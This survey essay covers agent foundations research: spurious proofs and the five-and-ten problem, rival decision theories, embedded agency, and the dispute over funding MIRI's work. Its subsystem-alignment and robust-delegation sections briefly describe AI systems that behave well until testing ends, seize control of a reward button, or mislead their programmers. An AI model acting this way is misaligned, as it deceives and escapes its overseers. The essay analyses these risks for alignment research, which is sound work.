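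Logical induction seems the natural way to replace the assumption about chess moves with something an agent could really have. But updateless agents rely on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Updateless agents also need a probability for everything they might observe. For an agent that learns by thinking, this includes its own future belief states, but a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the length problem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory produced no tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues describe the resulting version of updateless decision theory as not very good.

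Progress since then has been gradual. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski describes a second paper from 2025, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorem treated self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work as intended, whereas in the new paper any action can have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. An unsigned manuscript from 2026, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge how good its later choices will be, and argues that its preference for modifying itself then shrinks to zero on average as it learns. The argument still requires further conditions, such as independence between the agent's decisions at different points, or an obligation to explore. Demski's project for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, is to find out when one logical inductor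 should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI.

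## Agents that are part of the world they decide about, 2010 to 2018

A controller deciding whether to solder its circuits has to work out what would happen if it did and if it didn't. Any agent that chooses by consequences has to do the same with its options, which is difficult when the agent is a program that can read itself. Suppose the thermostat's program returns "on" at 17 degrees. This follows logically from the program, just as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048, so it is logically impossible for the same program to return "off" at 17 degrees. Philosophers call a question about what would happen if it did a *counterpossible*, and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that agents inside their environments need a decision theory that can handle such questions.

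AIXI avoids the difficulty because it treats its actions as inputs to the programs it considers. The action of an agent inside the world is one more fact about that world. Conditional probability doesn't help either. If the thermostat is certain it will return "on", the probability of a warm room given "off" is P(warm and off) / P(off), which is 0/0.

### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev proposed a way around this in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). In his set-up, the world is a program that runs the agent's program and returns a utility, and the agent can read both programs. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". When the search ends, the agent returns the action with the highest u it has found.

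Most of these sentences are about actions the agent won't take. The one about the action it does take has a true premise, so the utility it states is correct. The others have false premises, and an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If the agent could prove that it will not take action a, it could therefore also prove that a would bring a million dollars. It would then take a, which contradicts the proof. Slepnev concluded that such an agent can consider its options without ever noticing that all but one of them are impossible.

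This argument requires the agent to find the million-dollar proof as well as any less attractive one about the same action. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds lacks this protection. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. A malicious supplier can mislead this agent with a valid proof. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.

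### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first published online in 2018, describes an agent that misleads itself in this way. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Write A for the bill it takes and U for the amount it ends up with, which always equals A. The agent knows all this, including its own program:

- Spend a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
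- If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it finds a surprising proof that the smaller bill is worth more. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose PA has a proof of P. The agent's search succeeds, so it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes $5 and gets $5.
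3. The second half is true as well, because "A = 10" is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, which is true only because the agent turns it down. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a *spurious proof*. Searching longer for proofs doesn't help, and because the agent never takes the $10, it never gets evidence that would correct it.

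*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that this agent is not really trying to maximize utility, because its programmer told it to look for one arbitrary kind of statement. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making $5 the response to a proof and $10 the default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. In this simple world it would take the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone rewrites the world's program to pay the same amounts in a more complicated way, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious one first. The objection is therefore valid against the original example but does not remove the problem.

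### Attempts at a repair

Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. As long as PA proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof, so it cannot use one to derive misleading conclusions about what its options would lead to.

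Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, showed that a simple class of agents needs something like this rule. These agents know their search order, and for each action they stop at the first payoff they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best action starts with the highest conceivable payoff for every action. With the two bills, the agent would first try to prove that taking the $10 pays the maximum. If PA could prove that the agent won't take the $10, this attempt would succeed and the agent would take it. So PA has no such proof, and the agent's beliefs about both bills are correct.

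Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because it makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent that could edit its program might also delete the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the natural equivalent is to take any action it assigns probability zero, but this may only raise the probability to something infinitely small.

Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where this fails. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it would yield 10. PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2. Intuitively, action 1 would have yielded 10, since PA is consistent. But PA has a short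 proof that action 1 would yield 0, because the agent would take action 1 only if PA had proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent PA could do that.

Another common suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a little uncertainty ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but not that they are sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things, and it could go left for this reason alone without having learned anything about the paths.

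The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. This gives it real evidence, but only about unpredictable actions. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy will be found out and not hired. Experiments with random theft would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

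### Newcomb's problem

The interviewer's decision depends on a prediction of what the applicant will do. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

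Four decision theories compare the following expected amounts, where p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

| Decision theory | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | Opaque box |
| Updateless | $990,000 | $11,000 | Opaque box |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 | Opaque box |

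Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. The agent can no longer change what is in the boxes, so p is the same for both options and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Agents who reason this way usually find the opaque box empty. Their defenders answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that this is not a reason to be irrational.

Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about what the opaque box contains. If the agent takes only the opaque box, that box is 99% likely to be full, and the average payoff is $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, and the average payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

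This way of reasoning does less well in a case called the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Evidential decision theory, at least in its standard form, advises people who would enjoy smoking to abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. People who follow this advice give up a pleasure without lowering their risk of cancer.

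Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates whole policies. For each policy, the agent calculates the expected utility given that its algorithm always follows that policy, using the beliefs it had before it observed anything. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same expected utilities as evidential decision theory. The two theories give different results when the agent learns something before it acts.

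A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows how. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. Under updateless decision theory, she therefore keeps even a low card hidden.

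Besides having to foresee everything it might observe, an updateless agent must choose among far more options. With 2 possible actions and 10 possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the fact that two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, however far apart they are. They treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, and they assume the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function or something close to it. The agent asks what would happen if the function had a different output. If it returns "opaque box only", the predictor will almost certainly have predicted this and filled the box. The same theory lets people smoke in the imaginary world, because the lesion doesn't compute their decisions.

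In symbols, the three theories that choose single actions maximize different expectations of the utility V:

- Evidential: E[V | action = a]
- Causal: E[V | do(action = a)]
- Functional: E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

The *do* operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a given value and recalculates only what depends on it, leaving the variable's causes unchanged. Causal decision theory applies it to the agent's physical action, and functional decision theory applies it to the output of the agent's decision function F, given the observations x. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which brings it close to Dai's theory. But Dai's agent conditions on a statement about its algorithm as if it were evidence, while Yudkowsky and Soares's agent needs a diagram of everything that depends on its decision function.

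### Objections to functional decision theory

The best-known objection is a case called Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she simulated you and predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You can see the bomb, and no one will ever predict your actions again. Functional decision theory recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option to people who know exactly what each option will bring.

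Defenders reply that you should judge the rule you follow by how well it does across all the situations where it might apply. Going right costs $100 every time, while going left is free except in one case out of 10²⁴, when it kills you. On average, then, going left is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory on the related ground that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure.

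The same reasoning is more attractive in a blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, but she makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents would pay, so they get blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If that rate were 0.2%, refusing would cost $2,000 on average and the agent would pay.

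People who find it reasonable to refuse the blackmailer may still find it absurd to burn to death because a policy does well on average. The two sides disagree about whether rationality applies to single acts or to the rules behind them, and more examples seem unlikely to settle this. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that the two sides are trying to do different things.

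Another of MacAskill's objections is harder to answer. A predictor can be reliable without simulating anyone. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor asks people where they come from. The prediction then doesn't seem to depend on the agent's decision function, so functional decision theory should recommend taking both boxes, although taking one was the result that made the theory appealing. There may also be no fact about which function a machine computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or its makers may use the minus sign to mean "positive". MacAskill considers the theory a "promissory note" without an account of what depends on what.

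Demski suggested that the theory's supporters could accept taking both boxes when the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. This keeps the theory consistent but, as MacAskill says, gives up much of its original motivation. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves called the missing account perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl showed how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for finding what depends on a function's output. The theory therefore gives clear advice only when someone has already specified these dependencies.

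Academic philosophers have mostly been unconvinced. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Rice and Manheim observed in 2022 that no academic discipline related to this research, including philosophy, had embraced or fully evaluated it.

### Outside the game and inside the world

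Demski and Garrabrant trace these puzzles to the fact that real agents are part of the world they act on, which they explain with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every game he might be playing in his mind. Because he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. No fixed boundary separates her inputs and outputs from everything else, and the world is too big to fit in her head. She is made of the same material as her surroundings, so she can examine and alter herself, and parts of her can go wrong. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of Emmy. They divide what is missing into four overlapping problems.

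The problem of *decision theory* is how Emmy can choose when her choice is already a fact about her world, as in the five-and-ten problem. There are partial answers, but still no general account of what would have happened if a program had returned something else. The bounded form of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* applies to some programs that can read each other's code, and Duclaux and colleagues worked out many more cases of this kind in 2026. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues can cooperate with their copies, but may hold false beliefs about actions they never take, much like the agent that never takes the $10. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index also lists proofs from December 2025 by Brittany Gelb for an infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb-like problems.

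*Embedded world-models* are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. A complete model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. This can make an accurate model impossible even when the agent has enough room to store one. If the builders of a road will look at your map and then take a different route, any definite route you draw will be wrong. Reflective oracles solve the corresponding problem in games, given unlimited computing power. Logical induction handles uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs, and infra-Bayesianism tries to do without realizability.

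Emmy also needs several models of the same world at different levels of detail. People value things like friends and warm rooms, which do not appear in a description of atoms, and a machine that adopts a better physical theory may no longer be able to find what its goal refers to. This is called an *ontological crisis*. *Natural Latents*, a September 2025 post in the same index, is an attempt to find variables that stay stable when an agent changes how it describes the world. Nobody has a complete method for carrying a goal from one description to another.

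*Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goal. If programmers press a reward button whenever a machine does something they like, a clever enough machine will try to take control of the button. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead uses its present utility function to evaluate the predicted results of each plan. A plan to tamper with that function gets a low score because its results are bad according to the present function. But the agent still has to get its utility function from somewhere. If it bases the function on what people want, it might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

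Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from 2015, limits the damage from a badly specified goal. It chooses at random from the best-looking fraction f of a set of actions that people trust. If the goal misjudges the actions in the whole set by c on average, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. Choosing from the top 10% can make the error ten times as large, and choosing from the top 1% a hundred times. Somebody still has to supply the trusted set and estimate c, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues give another partial answer to whether an agent can trust its later self. They do not cover how a machine should take its goals from people who cannot state them exactly.

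*Subsystem alignment* concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. Engineers often solve a problem by searching a huge number of programs for one that performs well. The program they find may pursue a goal of its own, which only has to agree with theirs in the cases they tested. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, but people want many other things. A program that can detect when the tests are over could behave well until then and pursue its own goal afterward.

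Testing alone cannot rule this out. Suppose engineers need a program that prints only 1s, because a single 0 would be catastrophic, and they can run the program but cannot understand its code. Some programs print 1s for an extremely long time and then a 0. To be certain about a program of length L, the engineers would have to watch it for as long as the longest such delay among all programs of that length. The longest delay grows faster than any computable function of L, and so does the average delay, because the number of programs grows only exponentially. Requiring the programs to be fast doesn't help much, since a slightly longer program can print 1s for far longer before it prints a 0.

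Engineers who could understand the code might not need such a test. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, analysed in detail how a search can produce a program with its own goals, which they called a *mesa-optimizer*. Their analysis made the danger easier to discuss, but there is still no general search method that provably avoids it. The formal theory of agents helps less with this problem than with the other three.

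## How agent theory is supposed to help alignment: the dispute of 2016 to 2022

Solving the five-and-ten problem would not by itself show anyone how to make a trained neural network safe. Researchers at MIRI believed that work on such problems would eventually help, but outsiders often found their reasons hard to follow. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, had to decide how much of this work to fund.

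### The first outside reviews

MIRI submitted five recent results it considered especially good, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that take too long to check, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Four of the papers each had reviews from two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

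Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on self-reasoning programs. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. In the funder's summary, its advisers thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce the total output in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

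Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its judgement because so few people were qualified to assess the research. It also gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem in detail years before most others took an interest. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about the work.

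None of the five results was about decision theory, and the one MIRI thought most impressive had no outside reviewer. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Yudkowsky argued beforehand that a usable safety technique would probably have a core that takes three paragraphs to explain, and that a hard-looking proof showed where researchers were still flailing. He may be right, but then outsiders have few ways to tell whether the research is making progress.

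In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. One of its main reasons, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

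### What Soares and the reviewers disagreed about

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), accepted many of the criticisms in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One reviewer wanted to know how a particular system behaves rather than what happens in the limit, and recommended double Q-learning as an example of good research. Ordinary Q-learning trains a system to estimate the value of each action, but it tends to overestimate because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to pick the action and another to evaluate it, which corrects the error in this example. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

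Another reviewer doubted that Löb's theorem would be a problem for practical AI systems, since they could judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed. He didn't expect advanced AI to run on logic, and used logic because it was the main tool available for making exact claims about what programs do. But he thought that rules of thumb that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He wanted to understand why some kinds of self-reference are reliable and others fail, and treated the Löbian obstacle as a symptom that might reveal the underlying problem.

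That left two disagreements, which Soares thought explained most of the difference in priorities. He expected more difficulty than the advisers did in aligning smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also considered it easier than they did for basic research to change which kind of advanced AI people build first.

### Dewey's estimate and Soares's answer

Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, reconstructed the argument that he found most convincing:

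1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such an account, the designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

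Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's research would provide an account that applied to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a working AI system. The research also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, although other topics MIRI had proposed, such as getting AI systems to accept correction, had attracted several.

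He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches. Among these, he particularly liked the idea of training AI systems to reason in steps that people would endorse. His numbers were personal judgements, and he expected some of his reasoning to turn out wrong. Even so, a 10% chance was enough for him to want some of the work to continue, especially since few other funders would pay for it.

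Soares replied in the comments that he feared mistakes that look small early in the design. His example was the programming language C, whose designers in the early 1970s marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that miscount where text ends were still a major source of security holes decades later. He thought an advanced AI with a serious design flaw would most likely just not work, and he did not think every bug would be disastrous.

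Dewey had understood the argument to be mostly about dangers nobody has thought of. Soares said that MIRI also had predictable kinds of failure in mind. For example, a system may pursue a measure that matches its designers' intentions only while the system is weak, or it may have an incentive to mislead its programmers. He expected basic theory to help with many such failures at once. A better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for instance, should help people understand the first highly capable systems in general, which would make them better able to deal with deception or unstable goals.

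This explains why MIRI didn't match each theorem to a particular danger. It also makes the claim hard to check, because a theorem that solves no particular problem might still improve people's understanding. Soares's best evidence was that earlier basic theory had been useful in AI. Researchers use Bayesian probability to justify and analyse machine learning methods even when those methods don't do exact Bayesian calculations, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty could play a similar role.

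### Infinity and deconfusion

In a MIRI strategy update, Nate Soares (2018) explained deconfusion with a puzzle from his childhood. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused as he was at ten.

In the 19th century Georg Cantor found a way to think clearly about this by comparing infinite collections by pairing off their items. If we put eight new items in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Nothing is left over on either side, so adding eight items has not changed the size of the collection. Subtraction fails because removing infinitely many items from an infinite collection can leave none, eight or infinitely many, depending on which items go.

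Once somebody has resolved a confusion, other people can learn the result. Soares could think about infinity without talking nonsense by the age of 20, although he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor. He also gives an example from physics, in which Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams of electromagnetic effects, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the ideas in three lines of mathematics.

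Soares thinks alignment is at an earlier stage. A chess program evaluates only board positions, while a hunter-gatherer reasons about the real world, even with mistaken ideas about forest spirits. Some dangers seem to arise only in systems that reason about the real world, but he cannot say exactly what sets such systems apart. He argues that people could still build one by trial and error, as evolution did with humans, and find that its goals differ from the ones they trained it to pursue.

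He also points out that discussions of AI risk in 1998 often went in circles, with people saying things like "we could just unplug it". Two decades later, a teenager could avoid many of these mistakes by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is good evidence that people can become less confused about AI, but most of that progress came from informal argument, so it is weaker evidence that theorems about ideal agents are the best way to continue.

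### Aiming at the Moon before Newton

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, describes a world that wants to send a rocket to the Moon but has not discovered Newtonian mechanics or calculus. A character called Beth worries that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss it. She thinks it doesn't matter whether Google or the US government launches the rocket, because nobody knows how to aim one. She wants to study rocket trajectories before anyone tries to build the actual rocket.

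She is right to worry, because the Moon travels about 260,000 kilometres along its orbit during a three-day flight, and gravity bends the rocket's path all the way. Even with better engines or a more careful launch, the engineers wouldn't know which way to point the rocket. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier version of the analogy, separates this problem from those of reaching escape velocity safely and choosing where on the Moon to land. In AI, a company could likewise choose a good goal and build reliable software without knowing how to make a powerful system pursue that goal.

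The analogy explains why researchers might study a simplified problem that no engineer would face. It cannot show that AI alignment is at a similar stage, because a reader who thinks today's methods are good enough will reject the comparison from the start. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon, since engineers also had to solve many other problems. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the theory is missing, developing it may be only a small part of the work.

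### Definitions that survive optimisation

John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, gave a more specific reason for wanting exact concepts. A rough measure of something good often works until a person or machine tries very hard to score well on it. The easiest way to get an extreme score is then to exploit cases where the measure differs from the real aim. He argued that only the right mathematical definition of a concept, which he called its "True Name", can keep working when optimized this hard.

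His example is a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers don't want an eavesdropper to learn what is happening inside, so they make sure the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the internal one. Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, because the cases X = −1 and X = 1 cancel out. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that X is 0.

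The right concept here is *mutual information*, which measures how much one signal reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. In the example, it is about 0.92 bits. If the designers reduce it to zero, X and Y are independent, and the eavesdropper can learn nothing about X from Y.

Wentworth wants definitions this robust for the concepts that matter in alignment. Suppose researchers search a trained system for an internal process that pursues a goal of its own. If their test relies on a rough idea of what such a process looks like, training may produce one that the test misses. To define the process properly, they need to define optimisation, which may in turn require definitions of goals and world models, both of which are subjects of agent theory.

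The radio example is convincing within limits. In a real device, hardware faults and signals the designers forgot to measure can still leak information. A definition guarantees nothing about a device until someone shows that the device satisfies it, and engineers may have to accept a small leak. The success of mutual information also does not establish that concepts such as "agent" or "human values" have equally good definitions.

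### Four cases for the research

By 2020 people were defending and attacking the programme for several different reasons, often without saying which. Rice and Manheim separated four cases for it:

| Case | Premises | Who has made it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some results will be useful for AI safety, whether or not other research is more useful | Wei Dai, about decision theory | The research may also make AI more capable |
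| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while people are this confused about agency, and the research will reduce the confusion | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger, all at MIRI | Other research may do this too, and an imprecise theory may not help enough |
| Precise specification | People can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, and it will help with alignment | Demski has argued that such a theory is possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to use |
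| Prediction | People can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, and it will help with alignment | Wentworth | The same doubts apply to a more demanding theory |

Wei Dai's case is the easiest to defend because it makes no comparison with other research. He argued that studying decision theory helps people recognise failures caused by an AI's flawed decision procedures. The other three cases are meant to show that the programme deserves top priority and that alignment is impossible without it. Precise specification and prediction require a finished theory, but deconfusion does not.

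Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, although some critics seemed to attribute it to MIRI. Wentworth did endorse it. He compared a theory of agents to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the behaviour of a gas without following each particle. He didn't mean that the theory would forecast an agent's every move.

Rice and Manheim then combined the last three cases into one formula. In letters, the research programme is promising if

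S and M and [I or (F and H) or A],

where:

- S means that AI safety matters.
- M means that research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed.
- I means that even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI.
- F means that people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- H means that they can use this theory to help align advanced AI.
- A means that they can find a precise theory that predicts what arbitrary agents will do.

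Critics can reject the argument by denying S or M. Otherwise they have to deny everything in the square brackets, so proving that no precise theory exists does not answer the deconfusion case. The formula includes a premise that a theory for building agents would be useful but omits the corresponding premise for a theory that predicts them, even though critics doubt that either would be useful.

Treating every premise as simply true or false also hides part of the disagreement. Dewey's 20% is roughly his probability for the part in square brackets, and he reduced the figure to 10% because he hoped other alignment research would succeed. At those odds the programme should not be a top priority, but it may still deserve money as part of a varied research portfolio, which most people in the dispute favoured.

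### Is good reasoning messy?

Christiano's doubts concern F. In a 2017 summary of his views, Jessica Taylor listed the intuition that the details of reasoning well may be "messy". If a capable mind consists of thousands of specialised tricks, a short set of axioms might leave out most of what makes it capable.

Soares's answer about approximations applies here. A complicated system can still run into a simple obstacle, just as every engine obeys the laws of thermodynamics whatever its design. But this answer supports only a theory of what no reasoner can do. Such a theory is not enough to build a good reasoner, so precise specification needs more support than the answer provides.

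Richard Ngo had a similar concern in 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, reports that he meant the mindset that intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no short equation derives it from an animal's basic traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, and that MIRI's interest in an ideal decision theory came from assuming the opposite.

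The comparison with fitness doesn't settle much, since biologists have useful mathematical models of how fitness affects populations. An abstract theory of intelligence could be equally sound and still be of little help in designing a particular mind. Demski also denied that his work depended on realism. He didn't believe in a "true rationality" or a true decision theory. He worked on agents because he was still confused about them, and he thought AI safety fairly hopeless until he understood them better. Realism therefore matters far more to the search for a precise theory than to deconfusion. According to Rice's page, people cannot agree on what the disagreement is about. Ngo wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that he now held a view very close to the one he had criticised.

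### Too many steps from theory to practice

Rohin Shah objects that an imprecise theory can support conclusions only about things close to it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it. Economists, for example, have tried to build from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions. Each level introduces errors, and an imprecise theory gives no way to keep track of them.

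In alignment, the steps might lead from a theory of ideal agents to an understanding of machine learning, and from there to an advanced AI system. If, for illustration, each of three inferences along the way had a 70% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be only about 34%. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for such a chain.

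He did not object to correcting mistakes that are directly about AI safety, such as the belief that people could always unplug a dangerous machine. His objection is therefore strongest against work like Löbian cooperation or logical induction, whose connection to real systems takes several steps to explain. Defenders can answer that they are looking for a precise theory, but they must then assume that such a theory exists. If they say instead that imprecise insights are enough, they need to show how some particular insight would change what an AI developer does.

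### Other routes, and possible harm

Ngo argued in 2020 that research on machine learning also reduces confusion, and that cognitive psychology might too. MIRI had already argued in 2018 that systems built on principles like those then in use would be too opaque to align, even if people made them much more robust. But by then MIRI was also writing software to test its own intuitions, alongside the mathematics, so it evidently agreed that theorems were not the only way to reduce confusion.

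Dewey's preferred alternative was to train AI to reason in ways people would endorse, an approach that drew heavily on Christiano's work. In the comments on Dewey's essay, Wei Dai worried that this approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that the approach was easier to criticise because it was concrete enough to write as code. He added that MIRI's programme would share some of its problems, because Solomonoff's predictor and logical inductors can be unreliable in much the same ways as machine learning. This was a reason to work on the shared problems first.

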